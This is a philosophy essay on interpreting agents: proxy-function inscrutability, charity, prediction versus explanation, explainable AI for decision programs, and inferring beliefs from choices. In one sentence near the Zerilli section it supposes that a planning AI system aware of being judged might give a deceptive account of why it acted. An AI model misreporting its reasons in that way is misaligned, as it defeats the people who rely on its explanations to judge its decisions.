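McCarthy compared interpretation to breaking a code, and Dennett thought the comparison apt. In a cipher that replaces each letter with another, the message XYX might be "mum", "dad" or "pop". With a page of the cipher, almost any wrong choice for X and Y will produce gibberish somewhere, and two unrelated solutions are very unlikely to both produce sensible English. The comparison also explains why having more candidate propositions need not make interpretation harder. A long message has far more possible meanings than a short one, but its parts constrain one another.

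What an agent's states mean depends partly on where the agent is, even if its representations are very rich. Dennett borrowed Putnam's example of Twin Earth, a planet exactly like ours except for a difference people cannot detect, such as the chemical composition of what they call water. If someone exchanged a woman for her twin while they slept, neither would notice. Her belief that the boiler is on concerns the boiler in her own cellar because that is the one she has dealt with. The thermostat's belief concerns a particular boiler for the same reason. However, it is easy to invent a radically different twin setting for the thermostat, while the woman's has to be an almost perfect copy of her world.

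The weak point in the argument is its reliance on what we can imagine. Nobody can think of another setting for the device, which is some evidence that none exists, but it is not conclusive. Dennett admitted that two rival interpretations of a person might be about equally good, and better than any others. He thought radically different rivals were a problem in theory but negligible in practice for human beings.

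### Swapping the objects

Quine and Putnam's argument produces rival interpretations mechanically. For example, a language might have two names, "Heater" and "Lamp", and one predicate, "is hot". The heater is hot and the lamp is not, so on the ordinary reading "Heater is hot" is true and "Lamp is hot" is false.

If we swap the two objects throughout, "Heater" refers to the lamp and "Lamp" refers to the heater. "Is hot" then applies to an object when the other one is hot, so it applies to the lamp.

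| Sentence | Ordinary reading | Swapped reading | Truth value on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heater is hot" | The heater is hot | The lamp's partner is hot | True |
| "Lamp is hot" | The lamp is hot | The heater's partner is hot | False |

If the heater cools down and the lamp heats up, both sentences change truth value on both readings. The swap preserves the truth value of every sentence in every situation, and it works for any number of objects if each is given a stand-in that no other object shares. On the ordinary reading, "a is P" is true when the object that "a" names is among the P things. On the new reading, it is true when that object's stand-in is among the stand-ins of the P things. Since no two objects share a stand-in, these two conditions always hold or fail together.

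Adding sentences does not pin down what the names refer to. The truth of a sentence built with "not", "and" or "or" depends only on the truth of its parts. "Something is hot" stays true because "is hot" still applies to exactly one thing. If we add "is left of", it holds of two objects on the new reading when their partners stand in that order. Adding "Heater is the thing that warms the room" does not pin down the first name either, because the swap also changes "warms the room", which now applies to the partner of whatever warms the room, the lamp.

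Quine called such a function a proxy function and allowed it to be as strange as one likes. A course handout, *Ontological relativity II* (2019), describes a function that maps each object to the whole world apart from that object. "Harry is tall" is then about everything except Harry, and is still true. Putnam showed how to reinterpret "A cat is on a mat" so that, in the actual world, "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees, while the sentence remains true in exactly the same possible worlds. Donald Davidson accepted this sort of conclusion for names. Williams (2008) reports in *Permutations and foster problems* that Davidson saw no grounds for taking "Londres" to refer to London rather than Sydney, but Williams doubts that the argument works within Davidson's own theory of meaning.

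Quine concluded that reference is inscrutable, meaning that no possible evidence settles what a word refers to. He believed that all the evidence comes from what prompts speakers to agree or disagree with whole sentences and from the logical relations between those sentences. Steven Reynolds (1994), in *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference*, replied that the two readings differ even on this evidence. In his example, London's stand-in is Mount Everest, Everest's is the moon and the moon's is London. "London is foggy" then says of Everest that the place it stands in for is foggy. If a speaker became convinced that Everest did not exist, she would still agree on a foggy day that London is foggy, but she would no longer agree to the sentence about Everest. One can repair the proxy function by letting London stand in for itself if there is no Everest. Even then, Reynolds says, people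 can infer from the reinterpreted sentence that London has a stand-in, which they cannot infer from the original.

This is a good objection to Quine's reasoning, but it doesn't identify what makes "London" refer to London. Reynolds claims only that the argument is unpersuasive. The swap remains a difficulty for interpretationism, the view that having a belief consists in being correctly interpretable as having it. Williams (2007), in *Eligibility and inscrutability*, treats it as a fundamental challenge to Davidson's and David Lewis's versions.

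### Where the two arguments conflict

The swap changes only which objects the parts of a state refer to, and leaves the state's proposition the same. In terms of the count above, "Heater is hot" selects the same situations on both readings. Dennett's rival readings, by contrast, are different propositions, because a room may be too cold while the tank is full and the train is on time. One can therefore accept that the enriched thermostat's state is true just when this room is too cold, and still deny that anything settles whether a part of that state refers to the room or to the room's stand-in.

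The arguments conflict if one takes Dennett to mean that richness also settles what each part refers to. The bare thermostat's "too cold" state has no separable parts whose referents could be swapped. When an agent's states have recombinable parts, such swaps are possible, and the number of swapped readings grows with the number of objects. Two objects allow one reading besides the ordinary one, and ten allow 3,628,799. In this respect, adding structure seems to increase the indeterminacy, that is, the number of incompatible attributions that fit all the facts equally well. Dennett did say that the single interpretation is never dictated in principle. His test also depends on where else the device could operate, and a swapped reading does not change that, so the test does not count such readings as rivals.

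Putnam had a second argument that does concern whole sentences. The philosopher David Lewis reconstructs it in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984). Suppose the only constraint on what our words refer to is that our theory of the world must come out true. If the theory is consistent and the world contains enough things, some assignment of things to words will always make it true, so the theory could not be false.

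The toy language shows how this differs from the swap. Suppose an agent wrongly accepts "Lamp is hot" and rejects "Heater is hot". If "Lamp" now refers to the heater and "Heater" to the lamp, but this time "is hot" keeps its meaning, both judgements become correct. A later discussion, *Lewis on magnetism*, stresses that this was the paradox Lewis wanted to solve, and that it concerns the truth of sentences more than the reference of words. Putnam did not believe that reference was so loose. As PhilPapers' *The Model Theoretic Argument* explains, he meant the absurd result to count against metaphysical realism, the view that even an ideal theory could be wrong about the world.

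Dennett's argument is stronger here because he requires an agent's beliefs to fit what it senses and does, as well as to be true. An agent that accepts "Lamp is hot" and then holds its hands out to the lamp has made a mistake, and reinterpreting its words as about the heater would not explain its behaviour.

### Causes

Most people would reply to the swap that "Heater" refers to the heater because the heater, not the lamp, causes us to use the word. Putnam answered that this is just more theory. If we add the sentence "Heater refers to whatever causes people to say 'Heater'", the swap also changes what "causes" and "refers" mean, so the new sentence is true with the lamp in the heater's place.

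Lewis thought that Putnam had misunderstood the requirement. An interpretation can easily make the sentence about causes true, but the reply requires it to assign to each name the thing that actually causes the name's use. The swapped reading fails to do this, whichever sentences it makes true. Similarly, a railway cannot enforce its rule that passengers must hold tickets by calling whatever is in their pockets a ticket. Lewis conceded that a sceptic can keep asking what fixes the meaning of each new word in the reply, and that the person answering cannot win. But he thought that the reply may still be correct, because the rules of debate sometimes favour the wrong side.

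Lewis's distinction seems right to me as far as it goes, but it shows only that a causal requirement could exclude the swap.

Whether a state can represent the heater's being hot without also representing the lamp's being the partner of a hot thing depends on what counts as a cause. Williams sees a difficulty here, because the two necessarily occur together. If a state has the function of responding to one, it seems to have the function of responding to the other as well, unless events that always occur together can still differ in what they cause and in which states have the function of responding to them. Intuitively, they can. Someone who traced the warmth back from the sensor would arrive at the heater, and moving the lamp to the cellar would make no difference. Williams allows that a more traditional causal theory might help, but he does not want his own account to depend on such fine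 distinctions.

### Natural properties

Lewis himself looked for the answer in the things that words refer to. Adapting a proposal by G. H. Merrill, he argued that the members of some classes are objectively more alike than the members of others, and that this makes those classes more eligible as meanings. Silver things are more eligible than metal things, and metal things more than green ones. At the low end are miscellaneous objects, such as the one made up of the coffee in his cup, the ink in a sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe. One can refer to such an object, but it takes some effort.

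In the toy language, hot things resemble one another in a way that matters to physics. Their partners need not have anything in common, and one can specify them only by mentioning heat and then listing the pairs. The ordinary reading is therefore better, even though both readings make the same sentences true. For Lewis, the correct interpretation strikes the best balance between giving words eligible meanings and making the theory true, so eligibility alone does not decide what words mean. This is how people could have words for cats and stars long before they had any for the properties of quarks.

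Putnam called this talk of elite classes "spooky". Lewis answered that physicists also claim to discover which properties are fundamental. His reply works well against jumbled readings, but less well when the rivals are about equally natural. Quine imagined a linguist who hears the speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word might mean a rabbit, an undetached part of a rabbit or a brief stage in a rabbit's life, and all three are present whenever a rabbit is. Lewis admitted that the odder candidates seem only a little less eligible than rabbits, if at all, and he accepted some indeterminacy of this kind.

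### The most rational reading

In *The Metaphysics of Representation*, a summary of his book of the same name, Williams (2021) explains representation by combining causes with rationality. He begins with perception, and holds that human perceptual states represent things in roughly the way the metal strip in a thermostat does. The strip represents a certain range of temperatures because its function in the device is to bend in response to that range.

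Beliefs need a different account, because they can be false or unfulfilled without any malfunction. For example, Sally believes on good evidence that her garden wall will still be standing tomorrow, and then it falls down. Williams therefore takes the contents of perceptions and intentions as given, and holds that the correct interpretation of the states between them is the one that would make the agent most rational. In *Interpretivism and Inferentialism*, David Chalmers places this view in a tradition that includes Davidson and Lewis.

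The swapped reading now makes the agent less rational, so Williams rejects it. Suppose an agent has often seen devices become hot after someone switched them on, and concludes that devices that are on become hot. On the ordinary reading, this is a sensible explanation of what it has seen. On the swapped reading, the agent has concluded that the partners of devices that are on become the partners of hot things. That fits the same observations but explains them poorly, because being something's partner does not make anything happen.

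If he is right, richness helps settle what the parts of a state refer to. A thermostat draws no general conclusions, so it has no explanations that a swapped reading could make worse. But an agent that looks for explanations gives an interpreter a reason to prefer the ordinary properties. Lewis's reply differs because, for him, those properties are natural whether or not the agent explains anything.

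The philosopher Imogen Dickie objected that the reply works only in a world where properties such as colour help explain what happens. She imagined a demon who deflects balls at whim with a tennis racquet. Sally happens to see only red balls turning upwards and concludes that all red balls do. Colour explains nothing in that world, so it seems no more rational to think in terms of red than in terms of some contrived substitute. Yet surely Sally can still think about the particular ball she is watching.

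Williams replied that a good explanation does not have to be true. Sally's explanation is simple, fits what she has seen and uses the right sort of property, so she reasons well from misleading evidence. To defend this, he has to say that her way of reasoning only needs to be reliable in normal worlds, and that the demon's world is abnormal even for people who have always lived there. This resolves the case, but it makes the account of what words mean depend on a disputed account of what counts as normal, which Dickie could reasonably reject.

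Williams also worries about readings that agree with the ordinary one only inside a bubble around the agent. "Larger than" might mean "larger than" within the region that the agent and all its ancestors have dealt with, and "smaller than" everywhere else. Unlike the swap, such a reading changes the situations in which sentences are true, but only for sentences about remote places. Adding senses and actions to Dennett's thermostat would enlarge the bubble without removing its boundary. Williams relies on rationality here too, which is natural because an agent that extends its ordinary notion of size to distant galaxies is more sensible than one that reverses it at an arbitrary boundary.

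Williams (2008), in *The price of inscrutability*, argues that inscrutable reference would undermine ordinary reasoning, even if it made no difference to what anyone does. If nothing favours one scheme of reference over another, nothing favours keeping the same scheme from one moment to the next. But ordinary reasoning depends on stable reference. Someone who notes that the heater is on, and a minute later recalls that the room warms up whenever the heater is on, can draw the conclusion only if "the heater" still refers to the same thing.

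### Exact words and inexact desires

An agent's public words seem to be the surest way to narrow down what it wants. Dennett calls a person's "unextorted word" the best evidence of a desire. He also suspects that language creates many of the desires it expresses, since it is hard to see how a creature without language could want anything as specific as his example of a two-egg omelette with lightly chilled white Burgundy.

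But speakers often have to be more exact than they were before they spoke. Suppose a host wants a comfortable dining room, and any setting from 67 to 71 degrees would satisfy her. The assistant asks for a number and she says 69. Her answer excludes four of the five whole-degree settings that would have suited her. It may also change what she wants. Dennett observes that people like to stand by what they have said, and so acquire an interest in getting exactly what they asked for. If the host now complains that the room is at 70, an observer can correctly infer that she wants 69, but not that she wanted 69 specifically before the assistant asked.

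Conversation also constantly forces people to put imprecise beliefs into precise words, and anyone who attends only to the words may come to think of beliefs as sentences stored in the head. Dennett therefore distinguishes beliefs from opinions, which are more like bets on the truth of a particular sentence. His example is the ancient philosopher Democritus, whose physics he supposes, for the sake of argument, was entirely false. Democritus must also have had a vast number of ordinary beliefs, about which house he lived in and what to look for in a good pair of sandals, and a complete record of his stated doctrines would omit nearly all of them. Most of these ordinary beliefs were true, and most would have survived if he had changed his mind about physics.

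## How interpretation differs from prediction

Some philosophers have concluded that agents with richer minds call for interpretation, and that this is a different activity from prediction. If Democritus walked to the harbour one morning, he may have gone to meet a ship, to avoid a creditor or to watch the waves for evidence about atoms. A list of everything he said about physics would not explain why he went. Nobody has to choose between explanations like these for a thermostat.

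### From richness to interpretation

One can reconstruct the argument for this conclusion in four steps. Most of its parts come from Donald Davidson, though no single philosopher put it in exactly this form.

1. The richer an agent's representational language, the more contents could lie behind the same movement.
2. Only the agent's other attitudes show which of these contents was at work.
3. Someone who explains the movement therefore has to attribute many attitudes together, and to do this she has to assume that the agent is broadly rational.
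4. Explaining the movement in this way is interpretation.

For example, the household assistant that switched on the heater at six might have wanted to warm the room for the guests, dry a damp tablecloth or check that the heater worked. Suppose the host then sends a message cancelling the dinner, and the assistant turns the heater off. This counts against the last two goals, because both would still have been worth pursuing. But it counts against them only if the assistant understood the message and did not turn the heater off because it had learned that electricity was expensive that evening.

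Morton (1996), in *Folk Psychology is not a Predictive Device*, takes from Davidson the point that any belief or desire can be rationally consistent with any action, given suitable other beliefs and desires. A man who believes smoking causes cancer, and does not want cancer, can consistently smoke ten packs a day if he wants even more to look sophisticated and thinks smoking will help. A woman who thinks the front door is the only way out of a building may still avoid it because she thinks opening it will set off a bomb.

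This argument is compatible with Dennett's claim that richer representation narrows what an agent's states can be about. Dennett was considering all the connections between an agent's states, while this argument starts from a single movement. A single movement can fit many interpretations even if all the connections together fit only a few, just as one letter of a cipher could stand for anything even if the whole page has only one sensible solution.

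A more serious objection is to the claim that only other attitudes can show which content was at work. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore found no good argument that what a belief is about depends on the believer's other beliefs. Perhaps a thought is about flies simply because flies cause it. This need not undermine the argument, which is about evidence rather than what gives a belief its content. But someone who could look inside the agent might find another kind of evidence, so the claim is safest for an observer who can see only behaviour.

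### The principle of charity

Davidson asked how someone could come to understand a speaker whose language she did not know at all. He called this radical interpretation. In his example, Kurt, a German speaker, accepts the sentence "Es regnet" as true when it is raining near him. The interpreter would like to conclude that the sentence means it is raining, but the same evidence would fit if Kurt were always wrong about the weather and the sentence meant it was dry.

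She seems to be caught in a circle, because she has to know what Kurt believes to find out what he means, and has to know what he means to find out what he believes (Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas, *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*). Davidson's solution, the principle of charity, is to assume that Kurt is mostly right about things he can plainly see, and to work out what his sentences mean on that assumption.

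The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides the principle of charity into coherence and correspondence. Coherence requires the interpreter to find a speaker's attitudes largely consistent with one another. Correspondence requires her to treat the speaker as responding to the same features of the world that she would respond to in his place.

The interpreter faces a similar problem with actions. If Kurt picks up an umbrella, he may want to stay dry and believe that umbrellas keep off rain, or he may want to get wet and believe that umbrellas attract it. The principle of charity, on which she assumes that his beliefs are mostly true, favours the first explanation.

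Davidson thought that an interpreter cannot withhold charity and still interpret. He doubted that we could describe someone who shared none of our beliefs about the earth as thinking about it at all, even as thinking that it was flat. Malpas (1988), in *The Nature of Interpretative Charity*, accordingly treats charity as inseparable from holism, the view that attitudes have their contents only as parts of a larger system. Avramides (2025), in *Charity Goes Deep*, agrees with Davidson that charity is not optional, and draws on the work of the philosopher Stanley Cavell to explain why.

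An obvious objection is that people make systematic mistakes, so an interpreter who always assumes they are right will misunderstand them. In Richard Grandy's 1973 example, Paul arrives at a party and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." The only man he can see with a martini glass is drinking water and is not a philosopher. A philosopher is drinking the party's only martini out in the garden, where Paul can't see him. An interpreter who wanted Paul to be right would take him to have a true belief about the man in the garden. It is much more sensible to attribute to him a false belief about the man in front of him, because anyone in Paul's position might make that mistake.

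Grandy therefore proposed that an interpreter should attribute attitudes that relate to one another and to the world as similarly as possible to her own, even where this makes the speaker wrong. Pettit (1996), in *Three Aspects of Rational Explanation*, likewise allows an explainer to suppose severe obstacles to rationality, so long as she generally presents the person as more or less rational. This is a more plausible version of the assumption in the argument. The less an agent resembles the interpreter, though, the less she can rely on her own sense of which mistakes are natural.

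### What Oedipus wanted

In the Greek legend, Oedipus wants to marry Jocasta, the widowed queen of Thebes. He does not know that she is his mother, and he does not want to marry his mother. He left Corinth, where he grew up, because an oracle told him that he would. "Jocasta" and "his mother" refer to the same woman, but only "Jocasta" belongs in an explanation of what he is doing when he marries her.

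Someone who knew that Jocasta was Oedipus's mother could predict his behaviour by describing her either as the queen or as his mother. "He will go to the palace to marry his mother" correctly predicts where he will go and whom he will marry. But as an explanation of why he went, it attributes to him a desire that would horrify him, and it makes no sense of his flight from Corinth, which he left to avoid marrying his mother. An explanation has to describe Jocasta as Oedipus thinks of her, as the queen and not as his mother.

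The difference does eventually show in Oedipus's behaviour. When he learns who she is, he blinds himself, which we would not expect of a man who had wanted to marry his mother. So this case, like the umbrella case, does not prove that interpretation captures anything that prediction could never reveal.

Pettit draws a similar lesson for the social sciences. *Symposium on explanations and social ontology 1* (2003) reports his argument, from an earlier book, that a causal explanation of an intentional action must follow how people actually deliberate. People deliberate using the concepts their culture gives them, and they respond to features they notice in their options. He thinks rational choice theory, which treats people as choosing whatever they rank highest, does not meet this requirement. A rational choice theorist could predict the wedding by saying that Oedipus ranked marrying Jocasta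 above leaving Thebes, but this would not explain what he saw in the marriage.

### Forecasts that do not explain

The clearest case of prediction without explanation is an exact copy. Suppose engineers run a copy of the household assistant one minute ahead of the original, with the same inputs. They could forecast everything the assistant does and be no closer to understanding it. If the host asked why the heater was on, "the copy switched it on too" would not explain it. Zerilli (2022) makes this point about simulations in general in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*.

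The engineers could still use the copy to find an explanation by testing ideas about the assistant's reasons. For example, they could tell the copy that dinner was cancelled and see whether it left the heater off. The explanation would then be one of those ideas rather than the copy itself.

The beliefs and desires that let us predict an action can also leave us puzzled about why the person did it. Andrews (2012), in *Do Apes Read Minds?*, imagines that Alfred wants to buy milk and believes that the shop has some. We can predict from this that he will go to the shop. But someone who knows that he already has milk in his refrigerator will still want to know whether it has gone off, or whether he needs a large amount for something. For Andrews, an explanation answers a why-question, and what counts as an answer depends on what puzzled the person who asked. Manson (2004), in *Reason explanation*,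 also treats explanations by reasons as answers that relieve someone's puzzlement.

After his example of the Martians and the stockbroker, Dennett describes a Martian and an Earthling watching Mrs Gardner answer the telephone in her kitchen. She asks her husband whether he is coming home early and bringing the boss to dinner, and tells him to pick up a bottle of wine. The Earthling predicts that within an hour a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one of them with a bottle. The Martian, who knows all the physics but nothing about beliefs, predicts the same thing by an enormous calculation. Unless he also sees the pattern that the Earthling sees, the Earthling's success will look like magic to him.

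The Earthling uses the pattern the Martian misses to predict, so by itself the example shows two ways to predict the same event. It becomes relevant to explanation when we ask what would have happened if Mrs Gardner had acted differently. If she had asked for flowers, her husband would probably have brought flowers and, as with the stockbroker's order, it would not have mattered how she passed on the message. The Martian could work out each case separately, but he would not know that they all turn out as they do because the husband wants to bring what she asked for.

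Pettit calls an explanation that picks out what such cases share a programming explanation, a term he introduced with Frank Jackson. Their standard example is a sealed flask that cracks when the water in it boils. A particular molecule struck the glass where it broke, but if it had missed, another would soon have done the same. The boiling explains the crack because it made sure that some molecule would break the glass. Pettit holds that explanations by reasons are of this kind, but adds that they are also normalising and a form of interpretation. Programming alone would not distinguish explaining a husband's action from explaining the flask's crack, but only the first involves showing what made something reasonable from the agent's point of view.

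### Explanations that come too late to predict

Explanation can also succeed where prediction would have failed. In another of Andrews's examples, Brenda leaves her husband of twenty years because she has discovered that he was having an affair, and she does not want to be married to someone who would cheat on her. These reasons explain the divorce well. But a friend who knew them just after the discovery would have been unwise to predict that Brenda would leave, because the couple might have stayed together.

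Suppose that 40 out of 100 people in Brenda's position leave. The best forecast for each person is that they will stay. This forecast is wrong for the 40 who leave, yet many of them leave because of the affair.

Brenda left because of the affair. This explanation is incomplete, since it leaves out why she left when most others stayed, and a fuller account might mention her savings or her sister's spare room. But it is true whether or not anyone can add those details.

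### Hempel and Dray

The idea that an explanation is a prediction made afterwards has a respectable source. Andrews traces it to a 1948 paper by Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, who described an explanation as a valid argument from particular facts and general laws to the event:

facts C₁, …, Cₖ + laws L₁, …, Lᵣ → event E

Hempel, in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation and Other Essays in the Philosophy of Science*, calls this the deductive or covering-law model. In Anna's case, the facts are that she wants to catch her flight and thinks the roads are icy, and the law is roughly that people do what they think will get them what they want. Together, the facts and the law imply that she leaves early. Anyone who knew both beforehand could have used the same argument to predict that she would.

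In physics, one can sometimes predict a fact without explaining it. When the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a ten-metre flagpole casts a ten-metre shadow. One can calculate the pole's height from the length of the shadow and the sun's angle, but the shadow does not explain why the pole is ten metres high. Sailors also predicted the tides from the phases of the moon long before Newton explained the connection.

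Hempel came to doubt that every argument that predicts an event also explains it, but he still held that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction. The example of Brenda's divorce challenges this second claim, although the flagpole and tides examples do not.

The philosopher William Dray argued in 1957 that historians explain people's actions without covering laws. One of his examples was Louis XIV's decision in 1688 to take military pressure off Holland, which left William of Orange free to invade England. Louis expected the invasion to cause a long civil war in England, during which he could do as he liked in Europe. He was badly wrong, but once we know how he reasoned, we can see why the decision seemed right to him. For Dray, explaining an action means showing why it seemed right to the person who took it, so the historian does not need a law about what kings do in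 such circumstances.

Hempel replied that Dray had shown only that the decision was appropriate, given what Louis believed. People often fail to do what is appropriate. To explain why Louis actually made the decision, the historian must add that Louis was rational and that rational people in such a situation generally act that way, which brings back a general law. Hempel was right that Dray's account was missing something. But a law probably could not supply it, since the laws anyone can state about rational people have so many exceptions that they hardly imply what Louis would do.

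### Acting for a reason

Davidson pointed out in 1963 that a person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, but not do it for that reason. A man who carries an umbrella to support his bad knee may also believe it will rain and want to stay dry. Both reasons make carrying it sensible, but if he would have left it at home had his knee been healthy, only the knee explains why he has it.

Davidson concluded that the agent's reason must also cause the action. He agreed with Dray that explaining an action requires showing what made it reasonable, and with Hempel that this is not enough. But he denied that the explainer needs to know a law. We can be sure that a rock broke a window even if we can't state any exact law about rocks and windows.

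Even a reason that causes an action may not be the reason for which someone acts. Davidson later imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight and danger of another man on his rope, and realises that letting go would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that he loosens his grip. His belief and desire caused the movement and would have made it reasonable, but he did not let go for any reason. Davidson thought that the reason has to cause the action in the right way, and doubted that anyone could say exactly what the right way is.

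An interpretation can therefore make sense and still be mistaken, as the neighbour's account of the umbrella was. Predictions are still some of the best evidence for an interpretation, since she could have discovered her mistake by watching him during a dry spell. But the reason he acted is distinct from her ability to predict what he does next.

### Living with people without forecasting them

Morton doubts that people attribute beliefs and desires mainly to predict one another. He accepts that people know a good deal about what others will do, but he questions whether the information about others they use when deciding how to act consists largely of predictions of specific actions.

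In one of his examples, Yolanthe and Bruno have arranged to meet at a railway station, but a strike has disrupted the trains. Yolanthe remembers that Bruno likes high places and knows she likes optical curiosities, so she goes to the camera obscura above the gorge. She won't be at all surprised if he isn't there. In another example, Arthur has a carpenter build Zenaida a stand for tying bassoon reeds. Arthur can't say where she will put it or how often she will use it, but if he is right about her, she will be pleased.

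Morton distinguishes predictions, which people use to make a decision, from expectations, which result from the decision. Prediction is often too hard. If Rosemary and Basil both want the same parking space, for example, what Basil does depends on what he thinks Rosemary will do, which depends on what she thinks he will do. Ordinary people manage by looking for an outcome both people would find natural and doing their part.

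He also imagines a society in which people can tell from someone's manner whether he is in state A or state B. They play a game in which each player either cooperates or defects, and everyone follows the rule of cooperating with people in state A and defecting against people in state B. Typical scores for such a game give these results:

| Players | What they do | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Both in state A | Both cooperate | 3 each |
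| Both in state B | Both defect | 1 each |
| One in each state | A defects, B cooperates | 5 for A, 0 for B |

Suppose these people believe anyone in state A will usually cooperate. They are wrong, because someone in state A defects whenever the other player is in state B. But two people who see each other as in state A still do well, because they can follow the rule without predicting each other's behaviour. Following the rule may not be rational, since either of them could score 5 by defecting.

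Morton's examples show that people can use what they know about other minds without predicting specific actions. They are weaker evidence that prediction plays no part in this. Arthur predicts that Zenaida will be pleased, and a critic could say that Yolanthe has just made a prediction she has little confidence in. Morton claims only to have removed one reason for believing that people rely on predictions, not to have refuted that view.

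### Explanations people have to live up to

Andrews (2015) goes further in *The Folk Psychological Spiral*. Many different mental causes could produce the same behaviour, and she thinks people would usually be wrong if they tried to identify the right one. They mostly rely on norms to predict behaviour instead. We do not know what a stranger in a supermarket will buy, but we do not expect her to sing an aria or knock over the tinned tomatoes.

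When someone does something unexpected, others ask for an explanation, and giving one affects what she does later. Andrews imagines arriving late for a meeting and blaming the traffic. Her colleagues may accept this once, but she has now admitted that there is usually traffic at that hour, so they expect her to allow for it next time. Such an explanation makes her easier to predict partly because she then has to act consistently with it.

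Explaining an agent differs in this way from explaining the weather, which does not change when people discuss it. The difference also exposes a weakness in judging explanations by whether they satisfy people. Andrews says that people accept an everyday explanation when it makes behaviour coherent and understandable to them, whether or not it is accurate. People may well do this, but an explanation they accept can still be wrong. If someone was late because she stopped for coffee, traffic was not the reason, even if her colleagues accepted that explanation.

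### A model that predicts without showing the works

In *Minds, models and mechanisms*, Hochstein (2012) gives prediction a much larger role. He compares explanation by beliefs and desires to a phenomenological model, which describes and predicts how a system behaves without describing how its parts produce that behaviour. For instance, engineers model water in a pipe as a continuous fluid, although they know it consists of molecules. The fluid model predicts the flow better than one that follows the molecules, even though the molecules explain why water flows.

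On this view, talk of beliefs would remain useful even if neuroscience were complete. Hochstein thinks it also explains behaviour, but only in a limited way. If a dog barks at a shadow because he believes it is an animal, we can infer that he would not have barked had he recognised it as a shadow. But we do not learn what produced the belief or what would change it. Hochstein says we need to know the mechanisms in the dog's brain for that.

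The comparison explains well why people can predict one another while knowing almost nothing about brains. Hochstein calls the explanation limited because he is looking for mechanisms. But someone who asks why Oedipus left Corinth wants to know what he was trying to avoid, and she could not learn this from a complete account of his neurons unless she could also work out from it what he believed. Davidson's distinction does partly support Hochstein, though. When two reasons would each make an action sensible, the agent's behaviour may fit both, and knowing the mechanism could help show which one he acted on.

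### Judging a decision by a machine

Zerilli applies these ideas to programs that make or recommend decisions about people, such as whether to grant a prisoner parole. When the program is an opaque neural network, researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make such decisions understandable, often build a simpler model that imitates it. Critics object that the simpler model may not work the way the network does. Zerilli thinks such a difference often does not matter if the aim is to judge whether a decision was justified.

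In his view, an explanation is often good enough for this purpose if it has an intentional structure and tracks the system's behaviour. An explanation has an intentional structure if it presents the decision as the result of something like beliefs and a goal. It tracks the system's behaviour if someone can use it to predict the system's outputs much better than chance, even for new inputs. A person who knows the field can use such an explanation to judge whether the decision was right.

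Zerilli's best example is a network that sorted photographs of wolves and huskies. Researchers found that it relied on snow in the picture, because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow. "There is snow, so it is a wolf" predicts the network's answers, and anyone can see that it is a bad reason. He adds that we ask no more of people. If a council bans tall buildings, residents want to know what the councillors believed and hoped to achieve, and don't expect an account of their brain activity.

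He accepts that deeper explanations are sometimes necessary. For example, one system predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were more likely to recover. Doctors had probably treated these patients more aggressively, and without knowing this nobody could judge the system's recommendations.

Zerilli himself raises a case that is harder for his view. Suppose a program scores prisoners on age and criminal history, which both correlate with race, but does not use race itself. An explanation that cited race might still predict the scores accurately. Zerilli calls it somewhat misleading but valuable, because it draws attention to the correlation. But it does not give the basis for the scores, since changing a prisoner's race while keeping his age and record the same would not change his score. The difference also matters for an appeal, because a program that uses race directly calls for different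 objections and remedies than one that disadvantages a group through criminal records.

Zerilli says that to know why a system made a decision, we must know that the factors we cite were actually operative. He then equates this with being able to use those factors to predict the same outcome if events were replayed. The race example shows that these are not the same. An explanation of the program should cite what made a difference to the score, for the same reason that Davidson would not accept rain as the explanation of the umbrella.

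He also assumes that such programs act in good faith, because they are too simple to have deceptive motives. That assumption is reasonable for a network that only assigns risk scores, but much less safe for a system that can plan, represents the fact that people are judging it, and writes its own account of why it acted.

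## Inferring beliefs and desires from behaviour alone

Someone who watches a silent agent usually knows neither what it believes nor what it wants. If she knew what it wanted, she could infer a good deal about its beliefs from its actions, and vice versa. Davidson's interpreter faced the same circular problem with beliefs and meanings.

### Why the umbrella does not settle it

Suppose a commuter takes an umbrella whenever

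probability of rain × harm of getting wet > cost of carrying the umbrella

and carrying it costs him 1. If he thinks the probability of rain is 0.2 and getting wet would cost him 10, the product is 2 and he takes the umbrella. If he thinks the probability is 0.9 but hardly minds getting wet, so that it would cost him only 2, the product is 1.8 and he takes it too. An observer who sees him leave with the umbrella learns only that the product is more than 1.

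She could offer him heavier and heavier umbrellas until he leaves one at home. This would distinguish these two cases, because he would stop at a burden of 2 in one and 1.8 in the other. But it would not distinguish 0.2 × 10 from 0.5 × 4, because she would learn only the product and not the factors.

Seeing more of an agent's choices won't necessarily help an observer infer his beliefs and desires, even if she can offer him any options she likes. If we raise his probability of rain from 0.2 to 0.5, and multiply all his utilities in rain by 0.4 and those in dry weather by 1.6, every option keeps the same expected utility, so he makes the same choices.

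| Probability of rain | Option | Utility in rain | Utility in dry weather | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Take umbrella | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.2 | Leave umbrella | −10 | 0 | −2 |
| 0.5 | Take umbrella | −0.4 | −1.6 | −1 |
| 0.5 | Leave umbrella | −4 | 0 | −2 |

The expected utilities stay the same because 0.5 × 0.4 is 0.2, the old probability of rain, and 0.5 × 1.6 is 0.8, the old probability of dry weather. This holds for every option, including ones nobody has offered him yet. The same method works for any other probability of rain between 0 and 1, such as 0.8, where the multipliers are 0.25 and 4.

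Economists call utility state-dependent when it varies with the state of the world in this way. With the new numbers, carrying an umbrella bothers the commuter four times as much in dry weather as in rain, which could be true of someone who feels foolish carrying one in the sun. State-dependence is common when money is involved. A farmer who pays a high price for drought insurance may think a drought is likely, or he may think it unlikely but know how badly he would need the money.

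### Savage's theorem

The statistician Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that an agent's preferences can determine a unique probability for each event. In his theory, an agent has preferences between acts, each of which assigns a consequence to every possible state of the world. If these preferences satisfy certain axioms, the agent chooses as if it were maximising expected utility with one particular set of probabilities.

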